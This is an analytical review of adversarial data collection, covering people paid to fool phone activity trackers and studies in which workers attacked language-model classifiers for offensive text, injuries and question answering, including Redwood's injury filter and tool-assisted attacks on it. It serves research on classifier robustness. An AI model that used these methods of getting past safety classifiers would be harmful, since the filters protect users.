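Most of the evidence on how well the collect-and-retrain loop works for phone motion sensors comes from one small experiment. Saeb and colleagues gave 14 people a phone that distinguished walking from sitting, and paid them to fool it. Whenever someone succeeded, the researchers retrained the classifier on that person's movements and asked them to try again. They wanted to know whether retraining made cheating harder for the same person and whether it helped catch other people cheating.

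### How the experiment worked

The participants were nine women and five men aged 23 to 38. Each first spent five minutes sitting normally and five minutes walking normally, carrying a Google Nexus 5 however they liked, and these ten minutes of data were used to train a personal classifier. In the deceptive trials that followed, participants had to make the phone detect walking while they stayed seated in some trials, and detect sitting while they kept walking in others. They were otherwise free to do whatever they wanted.

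The phone beeped whenever it detected the true activity, so silence meant that a trick was working. It classified the activity once a second, and a trial lasted five minutes or until one of the two classifications had occurred 150 times. Participants earned $2 if they made more than half of the classifications wrong. The researchers then copied the sensor data to a desktop computer, retrained the classifier and put the new version on the phone for the next round. Each participant continued until their first failure, up to a limit of ten trials.

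The phone measured acceleration along three axes and rotation around the same three axes, 50 times a second. Its software cut this stream into overlapping four-second windows, with a new one starting every second. Each window held 1,200 numbers (200 readings of six signals), which the software reduced to 260 features, 130 each for acceleration and rotation. Some were simple statistics such as the average, extremes and spread of each signal. Others measured how abruptly a signal changed or how closely the signals from two axes moved together. The largest group, 57 of the 130, measured how strongly the signal from each axis oscillated at 19 frequencies, from roughly one cycle every four seconds to about five cycles per second. This range includes both walking, at around two steps a second, and shaking a phone by hand.

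The classifier was a random forest, a collection of 200 decision trees. A decision tree is a branching series of tests on the features, such as whether the vertical acceleration varies by more than a certain amount, with an answer at the end of each branch. Each tree was trained on a random sample of the training data, and at each branching point the training procedure could choose from only 16 randomly drawn features. The trees therefore relied on different measurements and made different mistakes. The forest's answer was the majority vote, so a successful cheat had to produce wrong answers from at least half of the trees at once.

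### Cheating became harder with each round

Four of the 14 participants failed at the first attempt. The other ten succeeded for one to three rounds of retraining, out of a maximum of ten rounds. Most participants fooled the phone more than 95 percent of the time in their first trial, and their success rates then fell from round to round.

The published accounts differ on the number of rounds. The article's results section gives one to three, while its abstract mentions people who needed five. According to Northwestern University's press release, *You Can’t Fool This Activity Tracker*, the researchers retrained the classifier up to six times. The larger numbers might come from counting the sitting and walking trials separately, but neither the abstract nor the press release explains them, so the detailed results are safer to rely on.

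To fake walking, most people shook the phone in their hand. They moved it back and forth in a line, drew circles with it, rotated it, or swung it as they would when walking. Some put it in a pocket and rocked their torso or legs instead. Faking sitting took more self-control. Most people tried to walk very smoothly, some changed their pace, and others moved the phone by hand to cancel part of the impact of each step.

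Saeb and colleagues argue that retraining pushed people to invent new tricks, which produced more varied deceptive examples than a single round would. Their evidence is a plot for one participant who fooled the classifier three times. The plot reduces the 260 features to two dimensions, and each round's fakes fall in a different area. This fits their explanation, although repeating the same shake at a different speed would also move the points.

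The experiment ended when participants "could no longer cheat", which meant only that a person had failed once, in a trial of at most five minutes, whereas real cheats can practise for weeks. Time spent looking for a trick counted against the participant. Someone who experimented unsuccessfully for the first two and a half minutes had already produced 150 correct classifications, which ended the trial even if their next idea would have worked. Someone who fooled the phone 45 percent of the time also counted as unable to cheat, although an app that gave credit second by second would still have recorded 27 minutes of walking for an hour of sitting.

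There was also no comparison group that kept cheating an unchanged classifier, so tiredness or boredom may explain some of the decline, though probably not most of it. When Wallace and colleagues included such a group in their experiment with text, its success rate stayed roughly constant. And a person whose trick works 95 percent of the time has little reason to switch to a worse one unless the classifier has changed.

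### Learning from one person to catch another

An insurer can't collect deceptive examples from every customer, so it matters more whether what a classifier learns from some people also works on others. After the trials, Saeb and colleagues pooled the recordings and trained baseline classifiers on honest data alone and "expert" classifiers on honest and deceptive data together. Both kinds had the same number of training points. The researchers trained the classifiers on data from 1 to 13 people, tested each one on held-out people, and repeated the procedure ten times with different selections.

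| People in the training data | Baseline accuracy on deceptive data | Expert accuracy on deceptive data | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 38% | about 59% | 21 points |
| 13 | about 47% | about 84% | 37 points |

The abstract compares 38 percent with 84 percent, and Northwestern University's press release repeats the comparison. But the first figure comes from classifiers trained on one person and the second from classifiers trained on thirteen. When both classifiers are trained on thirteen people, the gain is 37 points instead of 46, which is still a large improvement. With a single training person, however, the expert was right only 59 percent of the time on a task where guessing would give 50. The press release's claim that a tracker which learns how one person cheats will recognise the same behaviour in someone else is therefore much too strong.

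(The article also says that the gap between the two kinds of classifier did not depend on the number of training people. This is hard to reconcile with gaps of 21 and 37 points.)

The baseline's accuracy was below 50 percent, which is worse than random guessing. Participants had made these recordings specifically to fool classifiers, and in the first round they faced a classifier trained only on honest data. Any classifier of that type will do poorly on such a test, so some of the expert's advantage comes from how the test was built.

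The expert beat the baseline for every held-out person, though by widely varying amounts. The two kinds of classifier did about equally well on honest data, so the extra robustness did not visibly hurt performance there.

The honest data were very easy to classify, though, because they contained only ordinary sitting and walking. Washing dishes, cycling and rowing can confuse a tracker even when the wearer is not trying to deceive it. *When a Step Is Not a Step!* tested five activity monitors on ten people per activity, and all five recorded steps when nobody was taking any. Even the activPAL monitor, which correctly counted no steps during desk work, dishwashing, driving or rowing, was less reliable during cycling. Nobody knows whether Saeb and colleagues' expert would have handled such activities better or worse than the baseline.

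### The improvement was mostly in detecting fake sitting

The overall accuracy combines two different kinds of cheating. The article separates them by reporting recall, the share of each true activity that the classifier identifies correctly. The figures below are for the expert classifiers on deceptive data.

| People in the training data | Recall for sitting (people faking a walk) | Recall for walking (people faking sitting) | Overall accuracy |
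|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75.8% | 41.3% | 59.4% |
| 13 | 75.2% | 88.8% | 83.8% |

Training on the tricks of thirteen people instead of one improved detection of people who walked while pretending to sit, but on average made no difference to detection of seated people who faked walking. The improvement would be valuable to a hospital that wants to know when a patient has got out of bed, but not to an insurer worried about seated people pretending to walk.

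In Saeb and colleagues' figures, the difference between the two activities reversed when they trained on more people, from 34.5 points in favour of sitting to 13.6 in favour of walking, although they write that it disappeared. The article doesn't break down the baseline classifiers' results by activity, so readers can't tell how much of the 37-point gain came from each kind of cheating.

A recall of 75.2 percent for sitting means that 24.8 percent of the windows from seated cheats passed as walking. If an app gives credit for each window separately, an hour of shaking earns

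60 minutes × 0.248 ≈ 15 minutes

of walking. By coincidence, this is almost exactly what one insurer in the article required: customers got a 15 percent discount if they were active for at least 15 minutes a day. The best classifier in the study would therefore have let an average cheat qualify after about an hour in front of the television.

The app could require more consistent evidence by dividing each minute into 15 separate four-second windows and crediting the minute only if at least 12 look like walking. If each window had an independent 24.8 percent chance of passing, a cheat would get credit for about one minute in 90,000. But the windows are unlikely to be independent, because someone who has found a good way of shaking the phone will keep doing it. In the extreme case, a quarter of the tricks would always work and the rest never would. The average would still be about 25 percent,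 but someone who knew a trick that worked would get credit for the full hour under either rule. To choose between the rules, a developer would need to know how the errors were distributed over people and tricks, which an average recall doesn't show.

### Nobody attacked the pooled classifier

Saeb and colleagues conclude that developers can make activity recognition robust to deception by including deceptive data from a few individuals. Their two main results support parts of this conclusion but come from different classifiers. Success rates fell against personal classifiers, each trained on the tricks of the person trying to fool it. The 84 percent figure comes from the pooled classifiers, which the researchers trained after the trials and tested on existing recordings.

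The people in those recordings were all trying to beat a personal classifier while listening to its beeps, rather than trying to beat the pooled one. If the held-out people had tried to beat the pooled classifier, with the same beep and the same reward, its accuracy would probably have dropped, though it is unclear how far. People who attacked Ziegler and colleagues' retrained text filter still got past it, but they took longer.

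The held-out people also resembled the people in the training data in most ways that matter for cheating. They had the same phone, instructions and few minutes to work with, and most of them also shook the phone by hand. The test therefore shows that learning carries over to new people who use mostly familiar tricks, but it provides little evidence about unseen attacks. The researchers could have tested unseen attacks with the data they had, for instance by training without any rocking or leg-swinging and testing on those alone.

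The experiment required participants to carry the phone themselves, which ruled out some of the easiest tricks. Nobody could put it in a clothes dryer, attach it to a pet or give it to a friend, and Saeb and colleagues list all three as gaps. Saeb told the university's press office that the system could not recognise a tracker on a dog. The classifier also distinguished between only two activities. If running, driving and stair climbing were added, deceptive movements could make it confuse many more pairs of activities.

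The incentive was also modest. Each successful trial paid $2, so someone who succeeded at both tasks for three rounds would have earned $12. That seems enough to make people try for a few minutes, but people who could get a discount every year have more reason to persist.

### Shaking the phone, lending it and lying about it

Earlier work had trained classifiers on fake walking, but without inviting people to cheat again. *Advanced Pedometer for Smartphone-Based Activity Tracking* (Tomlein, Bielik and colleagues, 2012) described a step counter for an app that rewarded exercise and had a version for children. The software calculated the cosine of the angle between successive acceleration readings, which is 1 while the direction stays the same and dips with each step. Shaking the phone produced more regular and more frequent dips than walking. A small neural network received one second of these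 values (50 numbers) and learned from 269 such samples to output 0 for real activity and 1 for cheating.

The network's output averaged 0.06 for walking, 0.21 for running and 0.82 for cheating. Individual outputs varied by about 0.3 around these averages, so those for running and shaking often overlapped, and the developers proposed a stricter threshold for accusing someone of cheating during vigorous movement. Saeb and colleagues criticise the study for not testing the network by cross-validation, in which researchers repeatedly hold back part of the data for testing. But Tomlein and colleagues aimed only to make cheating tedious enough that children would find it easier to go for a walk, not to detect every cheat.

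*Anti-Cheating* (Alshurafa, Eastwood and colleagues, 2014) examines two ways of deceiving a system that monitors patients at home. Patients can shake the sensor themselves ("self-inflicted" cheating) or give it to somebody else who exercises on their behalf ("impersonator" cheating). The monitoring system came from a study of 90 African American women at risk of heart disease.

The first classifier separated shaking from walking, running and everyday activities such as driving and playing video games. Its accuracy was above 90 percent and its area under the curve (AUC) was 99 percent, meaning it would rate a random cheating sample as more suspicious than a random honest one 99 percent of the time. The second classifier learned each patient's own movement patterns from earlier recordings and looked for deviations from them. Its accuracy also averaged above 90 percent, with an AUC of 94 percent.

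The impersonator result shows, as Saeb and colleagues' experiment could not, that the overlap between honest and fake data depends on what the classifier has to decide as well as on the sensor. A friend's walk is real walking, but the friend's gait differs from the patient's, and a system with recordings of the patient can use that difference. An impersonator who has practised the patient's gait is harder to detect, and that case belongs with the studies of trained imitators.

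These accuracy figures are higher than Saeb and colleagues' 84 percent, but the classifiers aren't necessarily more secure. As Saeb and colleagues point out, the 2014 study did not examine whether people could still cheat once the classifier had learned from their fakes. A first batch of fakes consists mostly of obvious tricks, which are probably the easiest for a classifier to learn. Saeb and colleagues' test data also included tricks that people devised after a classifier caught their earlier ones.

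In a third form of cheating, people falsify the label without manipulating the sensor. Mairittha and Inoue (2018), in *Gamification for High-Quality Dataset in Mobile Activity Recognition*, had ten volunteers wear a phone on the arm and record their activities. The volunteers received a score for the quality of their records. On the third day, the researchers asked them to cheat, for example by recording a run while sitting at a desk. Each test used cheating data from one person and honest data from another, with a detector trained on everyone else's data.

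The detector caught 42 of 49 cases of cheating but also flagged 18 of 49 honest cases. Its accuracy of 74 percent would cause problems in practice. If one user in ten cheated and these rates held, about four out of five accusations would be false. The 98 cases recombine data from the same ten people, so the true rates are quite uncertain. Because all the cheating took place on the third day, the detector may have learned something about that day's activities instead of about cheating.

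Vecchio's *Labeling of Activity Recognition Datasets* reports more than 99 percent accuracy in detecting users who mislabel their activities. The method learns what accurate users look like and treats the others as anomalies, so it needs no examples of cheating. The figure can't be compared directly with Mairittha and Inoue's because the two studies used different data and methods. Neither study gave people who had been caught a chance to change their approach.

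### Forged data without a forger's movements

Someone with access to the phone's software can insert recorded data instead of shaking the phone. *Combating False Data Injection Attacks on Human-Centric Sensing Applications* (Xin, Phoha and Salekin, 2022) simulates an attacker who replaces part of a person's motion signal with other people's recordings, to make a walker appear to be jogging. The phone also runs an identity check, which compares the signal with the owner's usual movements. Adding more forged data makes the signal look more like jogging but less like the owner's movements.

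With 30 percent of each ten-second signal forged, the identity check rejected 48 percent of the signals, and the activity classifier detected jogging in 17 to 20 percent. With 80 percent forged, the identity check rejected about 84 percent, and the classifier detected jogging in 81 to 83 percent. If the two results are independent, multiplying the chance of passing the identity check by the chance of registering as jogging gives a rough estimate of how often the whole attack works. The estimate is about 9 percent for the first mixture, 13 percent for the second, and at most 14 percent for any mixture that Xin and colleagues tested. Combining the two checks gives considerable protection, although neither was designed for this attack, because forging more of a signal makes it more likely to register as jogging but also more likely to be rejected.

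Xin and colleagues also built a detector for forged signals. It cuts each ten-second signal into nine overlapping segments, compares all 36 pairs, and flags the signal if any pair seems to come from two different people. In a test on walking data from people outside the training set, it caught 85 percent of the forged signals and accepted 95 percent of the genuine ones. A more conventional neural network caught 72 percent of the forged signals and accepted 89 percent of the genuine ones.

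The comparison of individual pairs was much less reliable, with only 46 percent of mismatched pairs identified. Xin and colleagues explain why this can be enough. If two of the nine segments contain forged data, 14 of the pairs mix two people, and the detector needs to notice only one of them. With independent errors it would miss

(1 − 0.46)¹⁴ ≈ 0.0002

of such signals, or about one in 6,000. In the test it missed 15 percent. One likely reason is that the errors go together: if two people walk alike, most of the pairs that mix them will be hard to tell apart. The same problem would affect an app that gave credit for walking by the minute.

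This kind of detector would not catch the people in Saeb and colleagues' experiment, because someone who shakes their own phone produces a signal from one person throughout. It would also miss a user who records an hour of their own walking and plays the recording back every day.

### Work since 2025

Nobody seems to have published a replication of Saeb and colleagues' experiment in the eleven years since it appeared, or to have repeated it with wearable trackers, as they suggested. More recent research on fake movement has concentrated on machines.

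In February 2025, *Real Steps or Not* examined devices that rock a phone back and forth so that its owner collects rewards for walking. The researchers bought the two types on the market, for about $1 and $5, and recorded about five hours of their movements with six models of iPhone. They took real walking data from 187 people in six public datasets and set aside the data from 97 of them for testing. The best classifier, which combined a neural network with a simpler method that makes the final classification, had an equal error rate of 0.1 percent on people and phone models not used in training.

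This impressive figure depends heavily on the choice of model. At about the threshold needed to catch the machines, two versions of the network wrongly flagged 187 and 17 of the 18,876 honest test windows, while two other types of network flagged 5,462 and 6,003. Three simpler classifiers, including a random forest, had equal error rates between 21 and 33 percent. Nearly all of their mistakes came from one dataset, which the study attributes to its greater variety of walking styles. That dataset was also the only one recorded with a dedicated motion sensor instead of a phone or watch, which could matter just as much.

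The test included new phones, but both machines were already in the training data. According to the study, its model should also recognise more complex devices, which would cost cheats more. But neither machine was built to evade this classifier, and a manufacturer whose customers stopped receiving rewards would have reason to make its next model move less regularly.

In *Step Detection Enhanced by Anomaly Filtering*, Sayyaf, Zhu and colleagues (2025) note that too many movements resemble walking for anyone to identify and exclude them all. They instead filter out false steps with anomaly detection, which caught 82.5 percent of anomalous movements without needing examples of every possible trick. But the movements they list include dropping the phone and standing up, which nobody does to fake walking. People who deliberately imitate walking try to make their movements look as normal as possible,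 so they will probably be harder to catch with anomaly detection.

*A-Live* (2026) addresses stronger opponents, including AI-driven software and robots that move the phone. It looks for tiny movements that human nerves and muscles produce, assuming that machines can't reproduce them. This might stop the rocking devices, but it would not stop a person shaking the phone on a sofa, because a human hand produces those movements.

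## Controlled comparisons with ordinary data collection

When a classifier becomes harder to fool after retraining on deceptive examples, the deception may not be the only cause. Each round of collection also adds data, and more data of any kind can help. To isolate the effect of deception, researchers need a control group of people who produce the same number of new examples for the same task, but without a model to fool.

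Saeb and colleagues matched the amount of training data, but they trained their baseline only on honest movements and had no group that faked a walk without hearing the beep. Their 37-point gain therefore combines the effect of having any fakes in the training data with the effect of collecting them in a contest with the classifier. Most studies that separate the two effects use text, because it is inexpensive to ask two groups of people to write under slightly different instructions.

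*PeerReveal* (2026) improved a detector of AI-written peer reviews by training it on reviews from a language model that had been trained as an adversary. The detector's F1 score, averaged over three classes of review, rose from 71.0 to 81.2. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged items that were flagged correctly) and recall (the share of items that should have been flagged that were). Training on the same number of ordinary reviews, written by the same language model before its adversarial training, raised the score only to 72.4, so extra data explained little of the improvement. However, the attacker was a machine, and people are slower, more expensive and probably inventive in different ways.

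The choice of test matters as much as the choice of control, because a model has an advantage on test data collected the same way as its training data, whether adversarial or ordinary. A fairer test uses data from a third source. For security, the most informative test is to have people attack both finished models, but few studies do this.

### Writing questions with and without a model to fool

Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021), in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, randomly assigned people to the two methods so that neither group would have more skilled or motivated writers. Each worker read the first 100 words of a Wikipedia article, wrote five questions about it and marked the answers in the text. Of the 741 question writers, one group tried to fool the language model BERT, another tried to fool ELECTRA, a slightly better model, and the rest wrote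 questions with no model present.

All the groups worked from the same passages and earned 75 cents for five questions. Workers who were trying to fool a model earned another 15 cents for each question the model got wrong, so they could double their pay. The study took seven months, cost about $50,000 and produced more than 150,000 questions.

The researchers then built matched training sets. For every passage on which at least one of a worker's five questions had fooled the model, they counted the successes. If there were two, they took:

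- the two questions that fooled the model
- two of the same five questions at random, whether or not they had fooled it
- two questions at random from the group without a model

This gave three sets of 11,330 questions for BERT and three of 14,556 for ELECTRA, with the same number of questions on each passage. With the random selection from the adversarial group, researchers can distinguish the effect of trying to fool a model from that of succeeding.

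The table shows results for RoBERTa, a third language model that nobody attacked in this study, after training on the sets collected with BERT. Each score is the percentage of answers that exactly matched the correct one, and the last two columns are simple averages of the published scores.

| Training questions | Test: questions that fooled BERT | Test: ordinary questions | Three earlier adversarial tests | Twelve varied outside tests |
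|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks | 49.2 | 67.9 | 32.8 | 38.0 |
| Random adversarial questions | 48.0 | 72.5 | 33.5 | 42.6 |
| Ordinary questions | 42.9 | 74.4 | 24.3 | 43.9 |

Adversarial data helped on adversarial tests, including those that other researchers had collected earlier against other models. Ordinary data did better on the twelve outside tests, which range from trivia to biomedical questions. The difference was larger when the researchers trained BERT itself. It averaged 33.2 on these tests after training on ordinary questions and 23.4 after training on successful attacks, and ordinary questions were significantly better on nine of the twelve.

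The largest exception was a test called DROP, on which RoBERTa scored 38.1 with random adversarial questions and 24.4 with ordinary ones. But DROP's own questions were also collected adversarially, so this result fits the general pattern.

Models trained only on successful attacks did about as well on the adversarial tests as models trained on a random selection of attempts, and clearly worse on all the other tests. One reason is that people who are paid to fool a model avoid the kinds of questions it answers well. Of 1,130 held-out ordinary questions, 148 were "when" questions and 220 were "who" questions. Of the same number of questions that had fooled BERT, only 50 were "when" questions and 159 were "who" questions. A model trained only on successful attacks therefore sees fewer questions about dates and people, which are common subjects of ordinary questions.

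Wrong labels may be another reason. If a worker marks a wrong answer as correct, a model that answers correctly appears to have been fooled, so labeling mistakes end up being counted as successes. Kaushik and colleagues had separate workers check about 20 percent of the questions, and discarded all of a writer's work if at least a fifth of the checked examples were wrong. Some mistakes must have survived, given how many apparent successes failed Nie and colleagues' more thorough check.

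Mixing the new questions with the original training data removed most of the damage. RoBERTa trained only on 23,100 original questions averaged 46.6 on the outside tests and 26.7 on the three earlier adversarial tests. Adding randomly chosen adversarial questions raised the adversarial average to 37.0 and left the outside average almost unchanged at 47.0. Adding ordinary questions instead gave 47.7 on the outside tests and 28.7 on the adversarial ones. Adding only successful attacks gave 42.2 and 36.9, so discarding the failed attempts lowered the outside average by almost five points without improving the adversarial average.

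The study's conclusion that adversarial data offer no clear benefit for robustness to new kinds of data therefore seems a little too pessimistic as advice for security. A defender mostly wants resistance to attacks without a loss elsewhere, and the mixture with all attempts provided that for RoBERTa. BERT, however, scored about two points lower on the outside tests with this mixture than with added ordinary questions. The advantage also depended on the model. When ELECTRA trained on questions that people had written to fool it, it did no better on the earlier adversarial tests than when it trained on ordinary questions.

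### Twenty rounds on ten passages

People in that experiment attacked the same unchanged models throughout. Wallace and colleagues asked what would happen if collection continued for many rounds and the model kept learning. Because collecting data for years was impractical, they limited the task to ten passages and collected many sentences about each. A classifier had to decide whether a sentence was definitely true given the passage.

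One group of workers wrote sentences without a model, another against a fixed model, and a third against a model that the researchers updated after every round. Each group had between 104 and 121 workers and wrote 11,000 sentences over 20 rounds. The groups worked in parallel at the same times of day, and no worker could join more than one.

For the test, eight researchers wrote 1,000 sentences about the same passages, without a model to fool. They tried to make the sentences difficult and varied, and removed 21 that other people could not label reliably. This avoids giving either collection method an obvious advantage.

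After four rounds, the classifier trained on ordinary sentences was the most accurate. Its accuracy then levelled off, while the classifiers trained on adversarial sentences kept improving. After 20 rounds, the classifier trained on the updated-model group's sentences reached 84.4 percent accuracy, compared with 93.2 percent for people. It made 26 percent fewer errors than the classifier trained on ordinary sentences, which implies that the latter was about 79 percent accurate. The classifier trained on the fixed-model group's sentences was also more accurate than the one trained on ordinary sentences, but by a smaller margin.

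The differences were statistically significant, but the significance test accounts only for random variation in the choice of test sentences. It doesn't measure how much the results would vary if the researchers repeated the experiment with other workers, and they ran each arm only once. They also tested whether the data would help a newer model, ALBERT, which reached 83.1 percent with the ordinary data, 84.6 with the fixed-model data and 85.8 with the updated-model data. The order was the same, but the gaps were smaller.

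Differences in the sentences may explain why the adversarial data did better. In samples of equal size, the updated-model group used more distinct pairs of adjacent words (25,600 against 23,300) and wrote longer sentences (an average of 12.1 words against 10.1). Their sentences also contained fewer clues to the label. A classifier that saw the sentence without the passage guessed the label correctly 75.4 percent of the time for ordinary data and 69.7 percent for the updated-model data. The updated-model group's grammar grew more complex from round to round, while the grammar in the other two groups stayed about the same.

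Each adversarial sentence cost about twice as much as an ordinary one, because people took longer to write and check it. Wallace and colleagues argue that the adversarial sentences were still better value, since ordinary data had stopped helping much and buying twice as much of it would not have closed the gap. But for a team that can afford only a few rounds, the same results favour ordinary data, which was cheaper and more useful in the early rounds.

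### Why the two experiments disagree

The number of rounds explains part of the difference. Kaushik and colleagues' training sets for BERT had about 3.3 questions per passage, while Wallace and colleagues ended with almost 700 sentences per passage. A model may learn little from a small set of odd, difficult examples beyond their oddities, while a large set has enough examples to show a pattern. If so, Kaushik and colleagues measured the early stage, when Wallace and colleagues also found that ordinary data worked better.

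Updating the model also seems to matter, but it can't be the whole explanation, since even the group with a fixed model overtook the ordinary group.

The tests also differed, which may matter more. Wallace and colleagues' 26 percent figure is for new sentences about familiar passages. When they tested their three final classifiers on two outside collections with other passages, all three did about as well as one another and as the starting model. Twenty rounds of adversarial data therefore did not produce the general robustness that Kaushik and colleagues had looked for, though they did no visible harm.

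Collected attacks approximate the worst case when people can try a large share of the ways a system can go wrong, which is possible with only ten passages. Nobody can write 700 sentences about every passage that a general language system will process, so the result is encouraging for narrow systems but provides little evidence about broad ones.

Label checking is a third difference. Wallace and colleagues kept a sentence only if all three checkers agreed or, after a disagreement, four out of five did. This removed 30 percent of the ordinary sentences and 37 percent of those from the updated-model group. The updated-model group therefore outperformed the ordinary group with about 10 percent fewer training sentences.

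Deceptive examples were also harder to label in other studies. Ziegler and colleagues had two people label each text in their tests, and the two disagreed on 10.2 percent of the adversarial texts but only 0.4 percent of the ordinary ones. A comparison that uses one labeler per example will tend to underrate adversarial data because more of its labels will be wrong, but adding a second labeler makes adversarial data more expensive.

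### Offensive messages

*Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety* (Dinan, Humeau and colleagues, 2019) came closer to a real contest between attackers and defenders. The researchers started with a classifier trained on about 115,000 Wikipedia comments to recognise offensive language. Workers then tried to write messages that they considered offensive but the classifier would label safe. The researchers collected 1,000 successful messages, retrained the classifier, and repeated the process twice. Workers also wrote another 3,000 offensive messages without a classifier to fool.

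This is a useful control because the ordinary group also produced offensive messages. The group is like walking app users who shake their phones without a beep. Both sets have nine safe messages added for every offensive one. The table gives F1 for the offensive class after three rounds.

| Test | Original classifier | With ordinary messages added | With adversarial messages added |
|---|---|---|---|
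| Wikipedia comments | 83.3 | 82.1 | 78.0 |
| Ordinary offensive messages | 68.1 | 88.0 | 83.7 |
| Messages that fooled the classifier | 0.0 | 41.8 | 67.6 |

The original classifier scored zero by design, because the test contained only messages that had fooled it. The control group, which used only ordinary messages, raised the score to 41.8. Without that comparison, readers might have credited the adversarial messages with the entire rise to 67.6.

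However, ordinary messages helped mainly against the simplest attacks. On first-round messages, the classifier trained on ordinary messages scored 68.6, not far behind the adversarially trained classifier's 78.2. On third-round messages, it scored 13.7, while the adversarially trained classifier scored 59.9. Workers in the third round had to get past a classifier that had already learned from two rounds of attacks. They used less profanity and more negation, and ordinary writers seldom produced such messages. About 18 percent of the ordinary messages contained a word from a list of obscenities, compared with 1.2 percent of third-round messages.

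The adversarially trained classifier also raised more false alarms. On Wikipedia comments, its recall rose from 81.5 to 86.1 percent, but its precision fell from 85.3 to 71.4 percent. Of every 100 comments it flagged, about 29 were inoffensive, up from 15. That many false alarms might be unacceptable on a website with many polite users.

Workers had two tries at each of five points, and their average score fell from 4.56 in the first round to 2.56 in the second and 1.6 in the third. The share of messages that got through fell from 74 to 18 percent. Nobody wrote attacks against the classifier trained on ordinary messages, so it is unclear how much scores would have fallen with ordinary data. That classifier did so badly on the later attacks that it would probably have been much easier to beat.

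Dinan and colleagues then changed the rules slightly, so that workers had to continue a conversation between two other people with an offensive reply. The average score went back up to 2.89, and 77 percent of the replies got past the classifier, although it was the most robust of the series. In one example, a person says they enjoy reading, and the other answers that reading the menu doesn't count.

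More rounds of single messages would not have solved this, because the same words can be harmless in one conversation and insulting in another. A classifier needs the earlier messages to tell the difference. After training on such replies, the best classifier scored 66.4 with access to the conversation and 59.0 without it. Similarly, when a friend takes someone's phone for a walk, the defender needs another sensor more than additional examples.

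### How long a successful attack takes

All the comparisons so far used a fixed set of examples for the final test. Ziegler and colleagues also had people attack their finished classifiers, built to catch story continuations in which somebody gets hurt.

The researchers trained every version of the classifier on 166,210 texts. They replaced ordinary texts with adversarial ones, up to about 11 percent of the training data. Each day for 14 days, each contractor received a randomly chosen classifier and did not know which one it was. The researchers rescaled the scores so that the target looked the same for every classifier. Other contractors checked whether each apparent success described an injury.

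In a smaller experiment, contractors without special tools attacked the classifiers. The table gives the average minutes per successful attack, with 95 percent confidence intervals in brackets.

| Attackers | Baseline classifier | After adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Without tools | 20 (16 to 24) | 44 (31 to 67) |
| With word suggestions and highlighting | 13 (12 to 14) | 26 (24 to 29) |

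The time roughly doubled in both cases. The training sets were equally large, so the amount of data can't explain the increase. On ordinary stories, the retrained classifier missed as few injuries as the baseline and wrongly rejected 24.5 percent of harmless texts, compared with the baseline's 25.5 percent.

But an attacker with the tools needed only 26 minutes to beat the retrained classifier, not much more than the 20 minutes an attacker without them needed to beat the baseline. One moderately helpful piece of software therefore offset most of the effect of the retraining. Since attackers can share software as easily as tricks, a measured time per success is valid only for the tools people had when it was measured.

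Time per success also gives every success equal weight. Most of the contractors' later examples were indirect, such as a remark implying that a character's father has already died. The instructions encouraged this, because contractors had to push the score as low as possible while keeping an injury in the text, and the easiest way to do both is to make the injury barely noticeable. Using the same tools, one of the researchers took about an hour to get the final classifier to accept a continuation in which a character's heart explodes and he dies instantly. The contractors' weeks of attacks had not covered this kind of failure.

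Redwood Research, the AI safety organisation behind the project, later judged the work more harshly. In *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project*, Daniel Ziegler, posting as dmz (2022), wrote that the team had aimed for a system that never failed and "fell well short of that target". Adversarial training had not reduced the failure rate on random texts, and the worst kinds of failure remained. A colleague had found another blatant one in about 40 minutes. Ziegler also wrote that the tone of the team's original announcement had been too positive.

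In the post, dmz also suggests that much of the apparent gain behind the doubled times may have come from the classifier learning to treat quirks of the contractors' attacks, such as strange word choices, as warning signs, without getting better at recognising injuries. The gain for attackers without tools doesn't rule this out, because the training data also included texts that contractors had written by hand.

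A follow-up analysis supports this suspicion. At a 50 percent threshold, the classifier labeled more than 99 percent of the tool-assisted texts in the validation data harmless, although about two thirds of them described an injury. It had apparently learned to score these texts slightly higher, enough to matter at the extremely cautious threshold used in the tests, without learning to identify them as injurious.

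dmz doesn't conclude that the method fails, because the team could have applied it better. They updated the model only once while collecting attacks with the final tools, and many contractors kept repeating a simple trick that worked. Many small batches, with retraining after each, might have forced them to look further. This is the same advice that follows from Wallace and colleagues' results, but Redwood moved on to simpler tasks without testing it on this one.

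A larger model might also have done better, as the classifier had only 304 million parameters. In the comments on the post, Quintin Pope reported that GPT-3, a much larger language model, misjudged one of the blatant examples when he asked it directly but recognised the injury when he had it go through the text step by step. Nate Thomas of Redwood replied that this success was unsurprising, since the example came from an attack on a different model, and that the relevant question was how easily someone could find a failure by attacking GPT-3 itself.

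That exchange matters for all the older results in this section, which come from models now several generations old. Today's models would answer many of the collected questions correctly, but this would not show how well they hold up against people attacking them. Guo and colleagues had people attack a 2026 model before and after further training, and attacks became much rarer. Their figures can't show how much of that improvement an equal amount of ordinary training would have brought.

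### Cameras, robots and motion sensors

*Human-Adversarial Visual Question Answering* (Sheng, Singh and colleagues, 2021) moved from text to pictures. Workers looked at a photograph and asked questions about it until the model gave a wrong answer, which took about five tries and four minutes on average. At least two other people then checked each claim that the model was wrong, and about 14 percent of the claims failed. The remaining 28,522 questions became a test set.

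Models that answered around 70 percent of ordinary questions correctly scored between 25 and 29 percent on this test, while people scored 91. The attacked model scored 10 percent, but a model of the same design trained from a different random starting point scored 27. Some of the successful attacks had therefore exploited weaknesses specific to one trained copy, which retraining from scratch would have fixed without any new data. This is a reason to be careful with tests on which the original model scores close to zero by design, as in Dinan and colleagues' experiment.

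One of the tested models, VILLA, had already been trained to resist tiny computed perturbations. It scored about 25 to 26 percent, no better than similar models without that training. Resistance to these perturbations evidently did not help much with the difficult questions people asked.

Further training on some of the adversarial questions raised one model's score from 28.7 to 33.1 percent and another's from 27.4 to 32.9 percent. Sheng and colleagues didn't train a comparison group on an equal number of new ordinary questions, so the experiment can't show whether the adversarial ones helped more. The gains are also small given that the training and test questions came from the same process.

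The robotics paper *Adversarial Data Collection* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2025) did include ordinary recordings for comparison. A person steered a robot arm by remote control to pick up fruit and put it on a plate, and the robot learned from the recordings. In the adversarial version, a second person moved the fruit or the plate during the attempt, or changed the instruction halfway through, to disturb the task rather than to deceive anyone. The first person adapted, so the recording showed how to recover.

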